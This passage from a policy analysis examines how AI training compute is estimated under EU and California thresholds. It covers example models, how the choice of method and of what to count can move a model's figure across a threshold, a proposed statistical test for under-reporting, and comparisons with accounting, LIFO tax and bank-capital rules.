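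Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta trained alongside the 1B model, is a better clue. It has 2.6 times as many parameters, but Meta lists 460,000 hours for it, only 24% more. If each model's hours consist of a fixed part and a part proportional to its number of parameters, the two models imply a fixed part of about 314,000 hours, plus 45,000 hours for each billion parameters. At 9 trillion tokens, 45,000 hours per billion parameters corresponds to a utilisation of 33%, which is ordinary.

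The calculation suggests that most of the 370,000 hours went on something that had little to do with the model's size, such as waiting for data, or work for both models whose hours Meta split between them. Two models are too few to prove this, and Meta doesn't break the hours down. The hours may also include rejection sampling, since Meta used it after pre-training and it involves generating several answers and keeping the best, which leaves most of a chip's capacity idle during generation.

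Meta trained both small models by distillation, using the outputs of two larger ones, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Generating those outputs took 86,000 hours, but this doesn't explain the discrepancy because Meta lists those hours in a separate column from the 370,000.

The teachers' 86,000 hours could still put the 1B model above the 10^23 FLOP threshold. At an assumed 40% utilisation, they come to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and allocating half of that to the 1B model would raise its total from 6.6 × 10^22 to about 1.3 × 10^23. There is a good case for counting this compute even under the Commission's narrower definition for the 10^23 threshold, because Meta used the teachers' outputs to calculate each parameter update, but the definition's wording doesn't settle the question.

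Meta also mentions pruning, which means cutting parameters out of a trained model to make a smaller one. If Meta made the 1B model this way from Llama 3.1 8B, the 1B model started with weights that had already been trained. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *ÜberWeb*. Adding that would bring the total to about 7.9 × 10^23, not far from the Commission's 6.5 × 10^23, though for a different reason. The Commission's rule on inherited weights is part of its wider definition for the 10^25 threshold, and it is unclear whether updates to a model's ancestor count towards the lower threshold.

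Llama 3.2 1B therefore has at least three defensible totals, and the Commission's calculation isn't a good way to reach any of them. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed calculation when a hardware-based estimate is far from 6ND, and a tenfold gap is clearly far enough. The Commission could have computed 6ND itself, because the model card that lists the GPU hours also lists the parameter and token counts.

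### Larger models

For larger models, the two methods give much closer results. The next table covers three of them and the two small Llamas. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. The Olmo 3 figure is the 40,700 chip-days of its pre-training, converted to hours.

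The hardware-based column assumes the Commission's 50% utilisation for every model and uses the dense 16-bit peak except where stated. The last column shows the utilisation at which the two methods would give the same figure.

| Model | Chip-hours | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Hardware-based at 50% (FLOP) | Ratio | Utilisation needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 370,000 | 1.23 billion | 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10^22 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 9.9 | 5% |
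| Llama 3.2 3B | 460,000 | 3.21 billion | 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | 8.2 × 10^23 | 4.7 | 11% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 977,000 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.06 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit peak | 2.664 million | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit peak | 2.664 million | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 | 17% |
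| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.4 | 35% |

At the 16-bit peak, assuming 35% utilisation would have brought the hardware-based figures for all three larger models within about 15% of 6ND. The Commission's 50% is too high for these models. But an outsider would have needed the token count to know this, and would then have had less need for the hardware-based method.

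Using the developer's own utilisation doesn't always make the two methods agree. For Olmo 3, applying the developers' 41% utilisation to all the chip-hours gives 1.43 × 10^24 FLOP, 35% more than 6ND. Attention accounts for part of the difference, and most of the rest is probably due to the same mismatch between utilisation and hours as in the Beam example.

The two methods agree most closely for Llama 3.1 405B. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) quotes a model FLOP utilisation of 38 to 43% for its training, which gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP from the chip-hours. That is 3 to 16% higher than the detailed count by Erben and colleagues, which includes attention and comes to 4.06 × 10^25. Hardware failures explain little of the gap. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures, which came about every three hours, lowered utilisation by only 1%. The chip-hours may include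 the stages after pre-training, which the 15.6 trillion tokens used in the count don't cover.

For DeepSeek-V3, the choice of peak speed matters most. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in 8-bit, so an outsider following the usual advice would use the 8-bit peak. At 50% utilisation, the top of Epoch AI's typical range, this gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nearly three times the 6ND figure and 5% below the EU's upper threshold. The 6ND figure implies that the chips achieved only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. A regulator deciding which developers to question would put DeepSeek near the top of its list if it used the higher estimate, but would leave it off if it used the 6ND figure.

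### What developers publish with their models

Meta's model cards give the chip-hours, parameters and tokens, but no total in FLOP. *Please Report Your Compute* argues that training time and hardware are not an acceptable substitute for a total. For example, no utilisation was given for Model H, so the Commission had to guess one, and its guess was probably wrong by a factor of up to ten. The article also recommends stating the number format, which would show which of the two rows for DeepSeek-V3 to use.

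Nvidia's model card for *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* gives 550 billion total parameters, 55 billion active ones, and a 4-bit format for pre-training. Every trillion training tokens takes 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP by 6ND, so the model would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 30 trillion tokens. A hardware-based estimate would be harder to get right because Nvidia's newest chips have separate peak speeds for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit peak is at least four times the 16-bit one, so confusing those two would cause a larger error than the factor of two for DeepSeek-V3.

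*EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an open model, gives more detail than either company. Its developers calculated the model's training compute specifically to classify it under the EU's rules, and they name the method. For each stage, they multiplied the average speed the chips achieved by the chip-hours. Pre-training took about 235,000 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, at an average model FLOP utilisation of 21%. The total for all stages is 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below 10^23 even after adding the Commission's 30%.

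A reviewer who had only the chip-hours would probably have reached the opposite conclusion. Under the Commission's assumptions for A100s, a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, EngGPT2's 250,000 hours come to 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. EngGPT2's developers had a good reason to report a lower figure, because they had measured the utilisation and the Commission's value would have been a guess.

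Their calculation is open to question because the 21% may itself come from 6ND. There is also a discrepancy in the figures for training on long documents. This stage took about 20 hours on up to 512 chips, which would be about 10,000 chip-hours if all 512 ran throughout, but the reported total is 2,000. The job may have used far fewer chips for most of the time. Even if the higher number were right, the model's total compute would rise by only about 2% at the same utilisation, while crossing the threshold would take a 75% increase. Readers can check this because the developers published figures for each stage separately.

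### Figures without a method

The developers of the most capable models publish far less. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and that some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also said outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute. He gave no totals for individual models and no estimation method.

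Anthropic had earlier made a similar statement about Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a note reproduced by Willison (2025), a writer reports that the company said the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed above, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is consistent with the statement, but it also suggests that the model could have exceeded the EU's threshold.

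Outside estimates for Anthropic's recent models have mostly been higher than 10^26 FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI* puts Claude Mythos, which is a tier above Anthropic's Opus models, at about 10^27. It assumes three months of training on 200,000 H100s, or a similar amount of Amazon's chips, at 40% of peak 8-bit throughput, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. *Over eight months of progress in two* also suggests about 10^27, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. Both estimate what the company could have done with its hardware. Neither contradicts McCandlish, since "most" allows for a few much larger models.

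The conflict is sharper for the Opus models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4.x models, assuming the equivalent of 50,000 H100s working in 8-bit. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, he accepted that several were probably below 10^26 and revised his assumptions. He now guesses that Anthropic trained in 16-bit, which halves the peak speed, and used about half as many chips. He also lowered the active parameters from 650 to 450 billion and the training tokens per active parameter from 120 to 60. With these inputs, 6ND gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

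Nesov chose the new inputs to fit McCandlish's statement, so they don't confirm it. Both versions were plausible, yet they differ by a factor of four, which shows how loosely outside information constrains a hardware-based estimate.

Other outsiders infer compute from test results. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP on that basis and marks the estimate as low-precision. The approach assumes that a model gains about as much ability per operation as the models it is compared with. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, estimates from test results will tend to be too high for Anthropic's models, and the error could grow as its methods improve. His statement covers only one company, so it is harder to say how far it undermines industry-wide forecasts, such as the ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026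 projected in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

McCandlish made the statement while arguing for a lower threshold, 10^25, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so he is less likely to have understated the figures to avoid regulation. But 10^26 is also California's threshold, so the statement has legal weight there. The missing method matters more the closer a model is to 10^26. If another permitted method gave a figure 1.4 times as high, which is the average difference among the 23 models, any model reported above about 7.1 × 10^25 would cross the threshold, while one reported at 3 × 10^25 would stay well below it.

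The choice of which training to count could matter more than the estimation method. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, which is often omitted. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, or the earlier training of any checkpoint that a model started from. Nesov speculates that one of the Opus models learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If so, the Opus model's figure could be correct under the Commission's rules and still leave out the compute used to train a model several times its size.

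## Adding up the choices: the range of permitted figures for one model

Few developers publish enough to show how several choices add up in one model, so this example is invented. Suppose a developer pre-trained a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of them synthetic. A private teacher model with 100 billion parameters generated 20 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best quarter as the synthetic data. After pre-training, the new model generated 2 trillion tokens of answers during reinforcement learning, and the developer trained it on all of them.

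| Step | Adds (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Under the EU rule for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training by 6ND | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | Counts |
| Attention and other operations that 6ND omits, at 10% | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Counts, but a small omission is tolerable |
| Reinforcement learning, at 8N per token | 6.4 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^24 | Counts |
| Generating 20 trillion synthetic tokens, at two operations per teacher parameter | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.26 × 10^25 | Counts while the data is private |
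| Training the teacher on 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.06 × 10^25 | Need not count |

The first and last totals differ by a factor of more than four. The fullest count of what the European Commission requires is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the EU threshold. Dividing that by 1.3, the most that the Commission's error margin could allow, gives 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

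### Three separate ranges

One range comes from changing the estimation method while keeping the boundary fixed. If the developer counts everything the Commission requires but uses plain 6ND for pre-training, which leaves out attention, the total is 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP. If it uses the hardware-based method for pre-training instead, and the result is 35% above 6ND, as it was for Olmo 3, the total is 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.2 times as high. Both totals are over the threshold.

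Erben and colleagues would remove this choice by having developers calculate both figures and compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. For the invented model, that gives 1.30 × 10^25. The harmonic mean they recommend in their annex gives almost the same result. Neither average resolves the choice of boundary, since a developer can leave the synthetic data out of both figures.

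The boundary makes a much larger difference. With the fuller count throughout, the total is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP under Erben and colleagues' proposed rule. The Commission's rule adds the synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues' rule also adds the teacher's training, which brings it to 3.06 × 10^25 FLOP, 3.6 times the lowest total.

Even if everyone agrees on the method and the boundary, the Commission's 30% error margin allows the highest permitted figure to be 1.86 times the lowest. For a true total of 1.26 × 10^25, the reported figure can be anywhere from 9.7 × 10^24 to 1.79 × 10^25.

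### Which choices a developer can combine

Multiplying the three ranges gives a factor of about eight, but no developer can lawfully use that full range for one model. The next table shows how the invented model's compute figure changes when its developer combines choices under the EU rule.

| What the developer reports | FLOP | Position under the EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller count plus the teacher's training | 3.06 × 10^25 | Permitted, since leaving out the teacher is optional |
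| Fuller count | 1.26 × 10^25 | Permitted |
| 6ND for pre-training, other items in full | 1.18 × 10^25 | Permitted |
| Fuller count divided by 1.3 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Permitted only if the margin allows deliberate understatement |
| Fuller count, but only the synthetic tokens it kept | 9.6 × 10^24 | Breach |
| 6ND version divided by 1.3 | 9.1 × 10^24 | Breach |
| Fuller count, after publishing the synthetic data | 8.6 × 10^24 | Permitted |
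| 6ND for pre-training, after publishing the synthetic data | 7.8 × 10^24 | Permitted |

A developer can choose the method and the boundary independently, so it can take the lower option for both, as in the last row. But leaving out attention uses up part of the European Commission's overall margin, so the developer can't also subtract the full margin. A reported figure of 9.1 × 10^24 would cover true totals only up to 1.18 × 10^25, which is below this model's true total of 1.26 × 10^25.

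Counting only the 5 trillion synthetic tokens that the developer kept contradicts the Commission's rule on discarded samples. Even on the most generous reading, the 30% margin wouldn't cover the shortfall, because 9.6 × 10^24 plus 30% is 1.24 × 10^25, just short of the true total.

That leaves the developer two ways to get under the threshold. It could deliberately divide its estimate by 1.3, but this relies on a reading of the margin that is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify. It could also publish the data, which is legally safer but gives the data to competitors. If the developer keeps the data private and reports the figure it believes, every permitted figure for this model is above 10^25.

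If the teacher had generated 10 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the fuller count would be 1.06 × 10^25 and the 6ND count, which leaves out attention, would be 9.8 × 10^24. The developer could then bring the model under the threshold by leaving out attention alone, as was the case for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A company that modifies the model would prefer the top row because it would raise the one-third limit for modifications from 4.2 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could then use more compute than the original model's own training took and still not become a provider. The Commission says that the teacher's training "need not" be included, which doesn't forbid including it. A reviewer could object that the exclusion should apply equally to both sides of the ratio.

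### The same model under a statute that names no method

California's SB 53 has no error margin, but it also has no rule on synthetic data, teacher models or the answers generated in reinforcement learning. A developer could argue that it covers only pre-training and the later training itself, not the generation of data or answers. The invented model would then take 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP by 6ND, with six operations per parameter per token for reinforcement learning instead of eight. A developer that counted everything, including the teacher, would get 3.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times as much.

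For a developer that wants to report a low figure, how far it can go below the fuller count matters more than the whole range. In the EU, the lowest permitted figure using private data and an honest central estimate is 6% below the fuller count of 1.26 × 10^25. If the developer takes the margin literally, the lowest figure is 23% below that count. In California, the lowest figure with an arguable basis in the text is 39% below it.

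The invented model is far below California's threshold of 10^26 on any count. If every item were ten times as large, the fuller count would be 1.26 × 10^26, but the developer could still argue that the correct figure was 7.7 × 10^25 and that it had therefore not trained a frontier model. The argument might fail, particularly for the answers generated in reinforcement learning, because the developer could not have carried out that stage without them. But the state would have to win a dispute about what the statute means, whereas the Commission could point to a published sentence about discarded samples.

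### When a factor of two matters

Erben and colleagues play down errors of this size. In their example, an overestimate turns a run of 2 × 10^25 into one of 4 × 10^25, while thresholds operate on a scale of factors of ten. But both figures are above the 10^25 threshold, so the error doesn't change which duties apply. If the run had taken 6 × 10^24, doubling the figure would have pushed it over the threshold and added every duty that comes with systemic risk.

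The largest known training run in Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Halving or doubling that estimate leaves the model above every threshold now in law. A developer whose model used 10^24 FLOP could be off by a factor of five and still correctly report that the model is below 10^25 FLOP.

The best public starting point for counting the models close enough to the 10^25 threshold for the method to matter is Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which identified 33 models above the threshold and gave figures for 25 of them. Nine of the 25 are between 1 and 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's page also lists four models below the threshold but within a factor of two of it: Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24, Qwen2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24, and Yi Lightning and Meta's Movie Gen, both just under 10^25. Epoch AI counts 22 models that it believes are under the threshold, though it can't rule out that they are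 over it. Some of these may be among the four, and others may be well below half the threshold.

The same list has one model, Claude Opus 4, within a factor of two above the 10^26 threshold and four within a factor of two below it.

These counts are now well out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) starts from about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025 and forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Steady growth between those two points would give about 64 today. Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. The following totals assume that the share just above each threshold is still 9 in 25 and that about as many models are just below.

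| Threshold | Within a factor of two above, mid-2025 | Within a factor of two below, mid-2025 | Rough total, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 9 | 4 to 26 | 45 |
| 10^26 | 1 | 4 | 20, or anywhere from 7 to 60 |

The last column is a rough extrapolation from two weak assumptions. The figure for the 10^26 threshold may be too low, because the largest models now exceed 10^26 by a smaller factor than the largest models of mid-2025 exceeded 10^25, so more of them should be near the threshold. Nesov's revised guess of 7.3 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Opus 4.x models would put several Claude models in this group. Even so, there are probably only dozens of models for which the method could decide the outcome, few enough for a regulator to examine each one.

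Moving the threshold changes which models fall close to it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, which in mid-2025 would have left only five listed models within a factor of two of it. They also suggest a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, that would be 5 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's list has three models between 5.0 and 5.2 × 10^25. One developer's legal duties would then also depend on how someone estimated the compute of another developer's model. For example, if Grok 4 had actually used half as much compute, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^25.

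### How a bunching test works

If developers use their latitude to stay under a threshold, reported figures should be unusually common just below it and unusually rare just above it. Economists look for this pattern, called bunching, in tax data, where people may report incomes just under the level at which a higher rate begins.

To run the test on training compute, a researcher would sort the reported figures into narrow bands, each covering the same ratio, such as 8 to 10 × 10^24 and 10 to 12.5 × 10^24. The researcher would then fit a smooth curve to the bands further from the threshold and use the curve to predict how many models should be in the bands next to the threshold. An excess below the threshold matched by a shortage above it would suggest that some models had moved from above to below. If developers relied on the literal EU margin, the shortage should end at about 1.3 × 10^25,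 the highest true total that could be reported as below the threshold.

The test needs many models. There were nine models between 1 and 2 × 10^25 in mid-2025, so a smooth curve would put about three in each of these bands. Chance alone would put six or more in a band about 8% of the time, and seven or more about 3%. The count just below the threshold would therefore have to more than double before a researcher could be reasonably confident that the excess wasn't luck.

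It also needs figures that developers reported themselves. Outside estimates are too imprecise, and they don't show what a developer told a regulator. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Errors that large would hide any bunching. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates have a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, far wider than the bands.

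An outside researcher can also create a pattern by accident. Inflection, a US developer, reported that its model Inflection-2 took 10^25 FLOP to train. It later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 because it outperforms Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks and so probably didn't take less compute. That judgement is reasonable, but it moves the model from just below the 10^25 threshold to exactly on it.

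Developers may also write "about 10^25" because it is a convenient round number, so the researcher should check whether figures cluster at round values with no legal meaning, such as 10^24. Figures from before the law took effect would provide another comparison.

### Separating reporting choices from training choices

Developers can also stay below a threshold by training differently, so reported figures bunched just below it would not prove that they chose favourable estimation methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model with less training compute: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and letting the model use more computation when it answers. A developer could also stop training at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In most of these cases the reported figure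 would be low because the training compute was low, although under the Commission's rule the compute used to produce reused weights still counts.

A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by recalculating every model's total with the same method and the same boundary. If the reported figures bunch below the threshold but the recalculated ones don't, developers are probably using the freedom they have in how they report compute. If both sets bunch there, developers are adjusting the training itself. The recalculation requires token counts, chip logs and synthetic data records for models on both sides of the threshold.

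Outsiders can't get those records in the EU. Providers send their notifications through a platform that keeps them confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Article 52* page says the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. But a list of names doesn't show how far above the threshold each model is, and the models the test is about, those reported just below the threshold, would normally not appear on it.

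The AI Office is in a better position. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and expected providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients. If each supplied compute figures for several models, the Office might have enough data for a first test, although few of those models would be close to the threshold.

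With so few models, the AI Office might learn more by comparing each model's final figure with the provider's estimate from before the run. If final figures fall below the early estimates more often near the threshold than elsewhere, the Office would have a reason to ask what changed. This method compares each model with itself, so the result wouldn't depend on the shape of a curve. A developer might still have cut its training short for good reasons, but the Office could check that in the logs.

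### Evidence that developers use the latitude

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether training compute figures bunch just below a threshold, and there is no public case of a developer choosing a method to stay below one. The reports that could reveal this are confidential, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to how often it happens.

Two models offer at most suggestive evidence that developers choose an estimation method to stay below a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 6ND figure is just below 10^25, but it comes from published parameter and token counts, not from a report to a regulator. EngGPT2's developers chose a method that put their model below 10^23, but that method also gave the better supported figure.

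A position paper in the German parliament's lobby register is clearer evidence that companies care about the boundary. The paper, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. It argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data used in a large pre-training run, because developers are unlikely to use an entire synthetic dataset. The change would lower the invented model's total by 4 × 10^24 FLOP, to 8.6 × 10^24. The request may only reflect the burden of keeping records. The Commission's final guidelines still count this compute.

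## How accounting, banking and emissions rules limit a choice of methods

Companies have long been allowed to calculate profit, bank capital and carbon emissions by more than one method, and they often prefer one of the resulting figures. Regulators have limited the choice of method in several ways, with mixed success.

### Changing an accounting policy

Companies in the EU and many other countries prepare their accounts under standards from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8) covers changes of method. A company must apply the same accounting policy to similar transactions and from one year to the next. It may change a policy only if another standard requires the change, or if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information.

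After a voluntary change, the company has to explain why the new policy is better and recalculate earlier years' figures as if it had always used it. Suppose a company stops valuing its rental buildings at what they cost and starts using their market value. This year's profit may rise, but last year's changes too, so readers can still compare the two years on the same basis. The company therefore gains much less from timing a switch well than it would if the old figures stayed as they were. An earlier version of the standard let companies put the whole adjustment into the current year's profit, as the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB, explains in its notes on why the board removed that option.

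A change of estimate, by contrast, applies only from the time it is made. A company has to estimate how long a machine will last, for example, because it can't observe this.

Suppose a company buys a machine for €10 million and spreads that cost over ten years. After four years, it decides that the machine will last 16 years in total. It then spreads the €6 million still on the books over the remaining 12 years.

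| Treatment | Yearly cost, years 1 to 4 | Yearly cost from year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | €1 million | €1 million |
| Change of estimate, as IAS 8 requires | €1 million | €0.5 million |
| If IAS 8 required restatement | €0.625 million | €0.625 million |

Under the second treatment, profit before tax rises by half a million euros in year five. With restatement, it would have been the same in years four and five. A company that wants to show improving results therefore prefers to classify a change as a change in estimate. IAS 8 tends to allow this, because it treats a change that is difficult to classify as a change in estimate. This leniency is reasonable, because nobody can fairly redo an old estimate without using hindsight, which IAS 8 forbids.

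Accounting rules treat the measurement basis, such as cost or market value, as a policy, and the technique used to arrive at the number as part of the estimate. Under those rules, a switch from 6ND to the hardware-based method would probably be a change of estimate, and the developer would leave its earlier figures unchanged.

Changes of estimate can be very large. In 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, extended the assumed life of its servers from four years to six. According to its annual report, this and a smaller change for network equipment reduced that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. Alphabet reports under US rules, which treat changes of estimate in much the same way as IAS 8, and it had to disclose the amount, so an analyst could add it back. IAS 8 also requires companies to disclose the nature and amount of such a change. For changes of estimate, readers are therefore protected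 by disclosure, but only if they look at the notes.

Companies have also found the line hard to apply. The IASB added a definition of accounting estimates in 2021 for that reason.

Under IAS 8, a company may normally ignore a requirement of the accounting standards if the effect is immaterial. But it may not make even an immaterial departure to achieve a particular presentation of its results. This exception doesn't restrict a choice between two permitted policies.

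### Tying the tax figure to the shareholders' figure

US tax law limits one choice of accounting method by attaching a disadvantage to it elsewhere. A shop that buys identical goods at different prices has to choose which ones to count as sold. It can assume that it sold the newest goods first (last-in, first-out, or LIFO) or the oldest first (first-in, first-out, or FIFO).

Suppose a company buys 100 units at $10 each, then another 100 at $12, and sells 100 at $15. It has no other costs and pays tax at 21%.

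| | FIFO | LIFO |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the goods sold | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Profit before tax | $500 | $300 |
| Tax | $105 | $63 |
| Profit after tax | $395 | $237 |

When prices rise, LIFO reduces tax. Without a rule against it, the company would use LIFO for the tax authority and FIFO for its shareholders. The US *Internal Revenue Code* prevents this by allowing LIFO for tax only if the company has used no other method to calculate the profit it reports to its owners or lenders. To save $42 in tax, the company in the example has to report $158 less profit after tax.

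The tax authority doesn't need to decide which method is more accurate, because either choice has a drawback for the company. A company that adopts LIFO must keep using it in later years unless the authority approves a change. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), it must also establish that it used no other method in the reports covered by the conformity rule. If it breaks that rule, the authority can make it give up LIFO.

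Companies have tested which entity counts as the reporter. In the US Tax Court's *Insilco Corp. v. Commissioner* (1979), subsidiaries used LIFO for tax while their parent used an average-cost method in its reports to shareholders. The court accepted this because they were separate taxpayers. Congress ended this in 1984 by treating financially related companies as one taxpayer under the LIFO conformity rule.

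That still left the problem of foreign parents, which often can't use LIFO in their group accounts because international standards ban it. In *Private Letter Ruling 201550031* (2015), the IRS, the US tax authority, let a foreign parent with substantial operations abroad publish group accounts by another method while its US subsidiary kept using LIFO. It did not allow separate non-LIFO accounts for the subsidiary to go to shareholders or creditors.

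The IRS's *LIFO Conformity*, a guide for its examiners, mentions other exceptions, the most important of which lets a company publish non-LIFO figures as a supplement to its main income statement. Investors can therefore often work out profit under another method, which should weaken the deterrent. Yet many US companies stayed off LIFO during the high inflation of the 1970s, when it would have cut their taxes. Some had falling costs or small inventories, but accounting researchers have struggled to explain the rest without assuming that managers cared about the headline profit. If so, the rule deterred these companies even though a careful investor could have worked out their non-LIFO profit.

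### Testing banks' models on the same portfolio

A bank has to fund part of its business with capital that can absorb losses. The minimum depends on its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments multiplied by percentages that reflect their risk. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50, and at the basic 8% requirement the bank needs €4 of capital for it.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international banking rules, sets standard methods for calculating how much capital a bank must hold. It also lets banks use their own models for some risks if their supervisor approves. A lower risk estimate lets a bank hold less capital, so the bank has an incentive to choose a model that produces one, much as a developer near a compute threshold has an incentive to choose a method that gives a lower figure.

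The Basel Committee had 17 banks in nine countries measure the risk of identical, invented trading portfolios to see how much their models affected the results. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports capital requirements for the broadest portfolio from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, a factor of about three, with a standard deviation of 26% of the mean. Supervisors had approved all the models, and the committee did not try to judge which banks were right.

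Supervisors also multiply the model results by a factor that varies between banks. Setting the factor to three for every bank didn't narrow the range. The committee then recalculated one common risk measure using the same three assumptions for every bank, including how many years of market data to use. This removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses that the banks calculated for the same portfolio.

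Invented portfolios show only how far apart the results could be. For ordinary lending, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) found a smaller effect. The Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. These differences could move an outlying bank's capital ratio from 10% to 8% or 12%, though most banks differed by less.

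The same study looked at the actual assets of more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights reflected real differences in what they owned. A low average was therefore weak evidence of a favourable model. The committee could separate differences in assets from differences in models only because it had also asked banks to assess the same borrowers.

The Basel Committee also compared banks' estimates with actual defaults, because agreement between banks wouldn't show that their models were right. Its *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) found that, across 35 banks, the average estimated chance of default was reasonably close to the actual default rate. The gaps were much larger at individual banks, partly because of local conditions, and some estimates had no empirical support.

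### A floor under the banks' own figures

The committee's main answer was the output floor, which the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* defines. A bank has to use the higher of two totals:

- its risk-weighted assets under the methods it has chosen, including its own models
- 72.5% of its risk-weighted assets under the standard methods

In the committee's example, a bank's chosen methods give 76 and the standard methods give 140. The bank can't use a figure below 72.5% of the standard one, so it has to use 101.5, a third more than its own figure. If two other banks with the same assets had models that gave 60 and 120, the bank with 60 would also have to use 101.5 and the bank with 120 would keep its figure. The highest of the three figures would then be 1.18 times the lowest instead of twice the lowest.

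The floor applies only to the total, so a bank can go far below the standard method on some assets as long as the sum is high enough. In the example, the bank's model gives 5 for one class of assets, where the standard method gives 32.

The committee also bars banks from using their own models to calculate the standard figure. When it ran a test in 2013, the rules already set a floor for one complex type of portfolio, but banks calculated that floor partly from their own estimates of default risk. This supposedly standard figure varied more between banks than any of the model results it was meant to limit.

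It is too early to say whether the output floor has made banks more comparable. The Basel Committee (2025) reports that the floor was in effect in about 80% of its member jurisdictions by October 2025, but many are still phasing it in. The floor does bind on some banks, and the committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025* estimates that it would add 3.6% to the minimum capital of the smaller banks in the sample once fully in force. EU supervisors still run tests on invented portfolios, most recently in the European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026).

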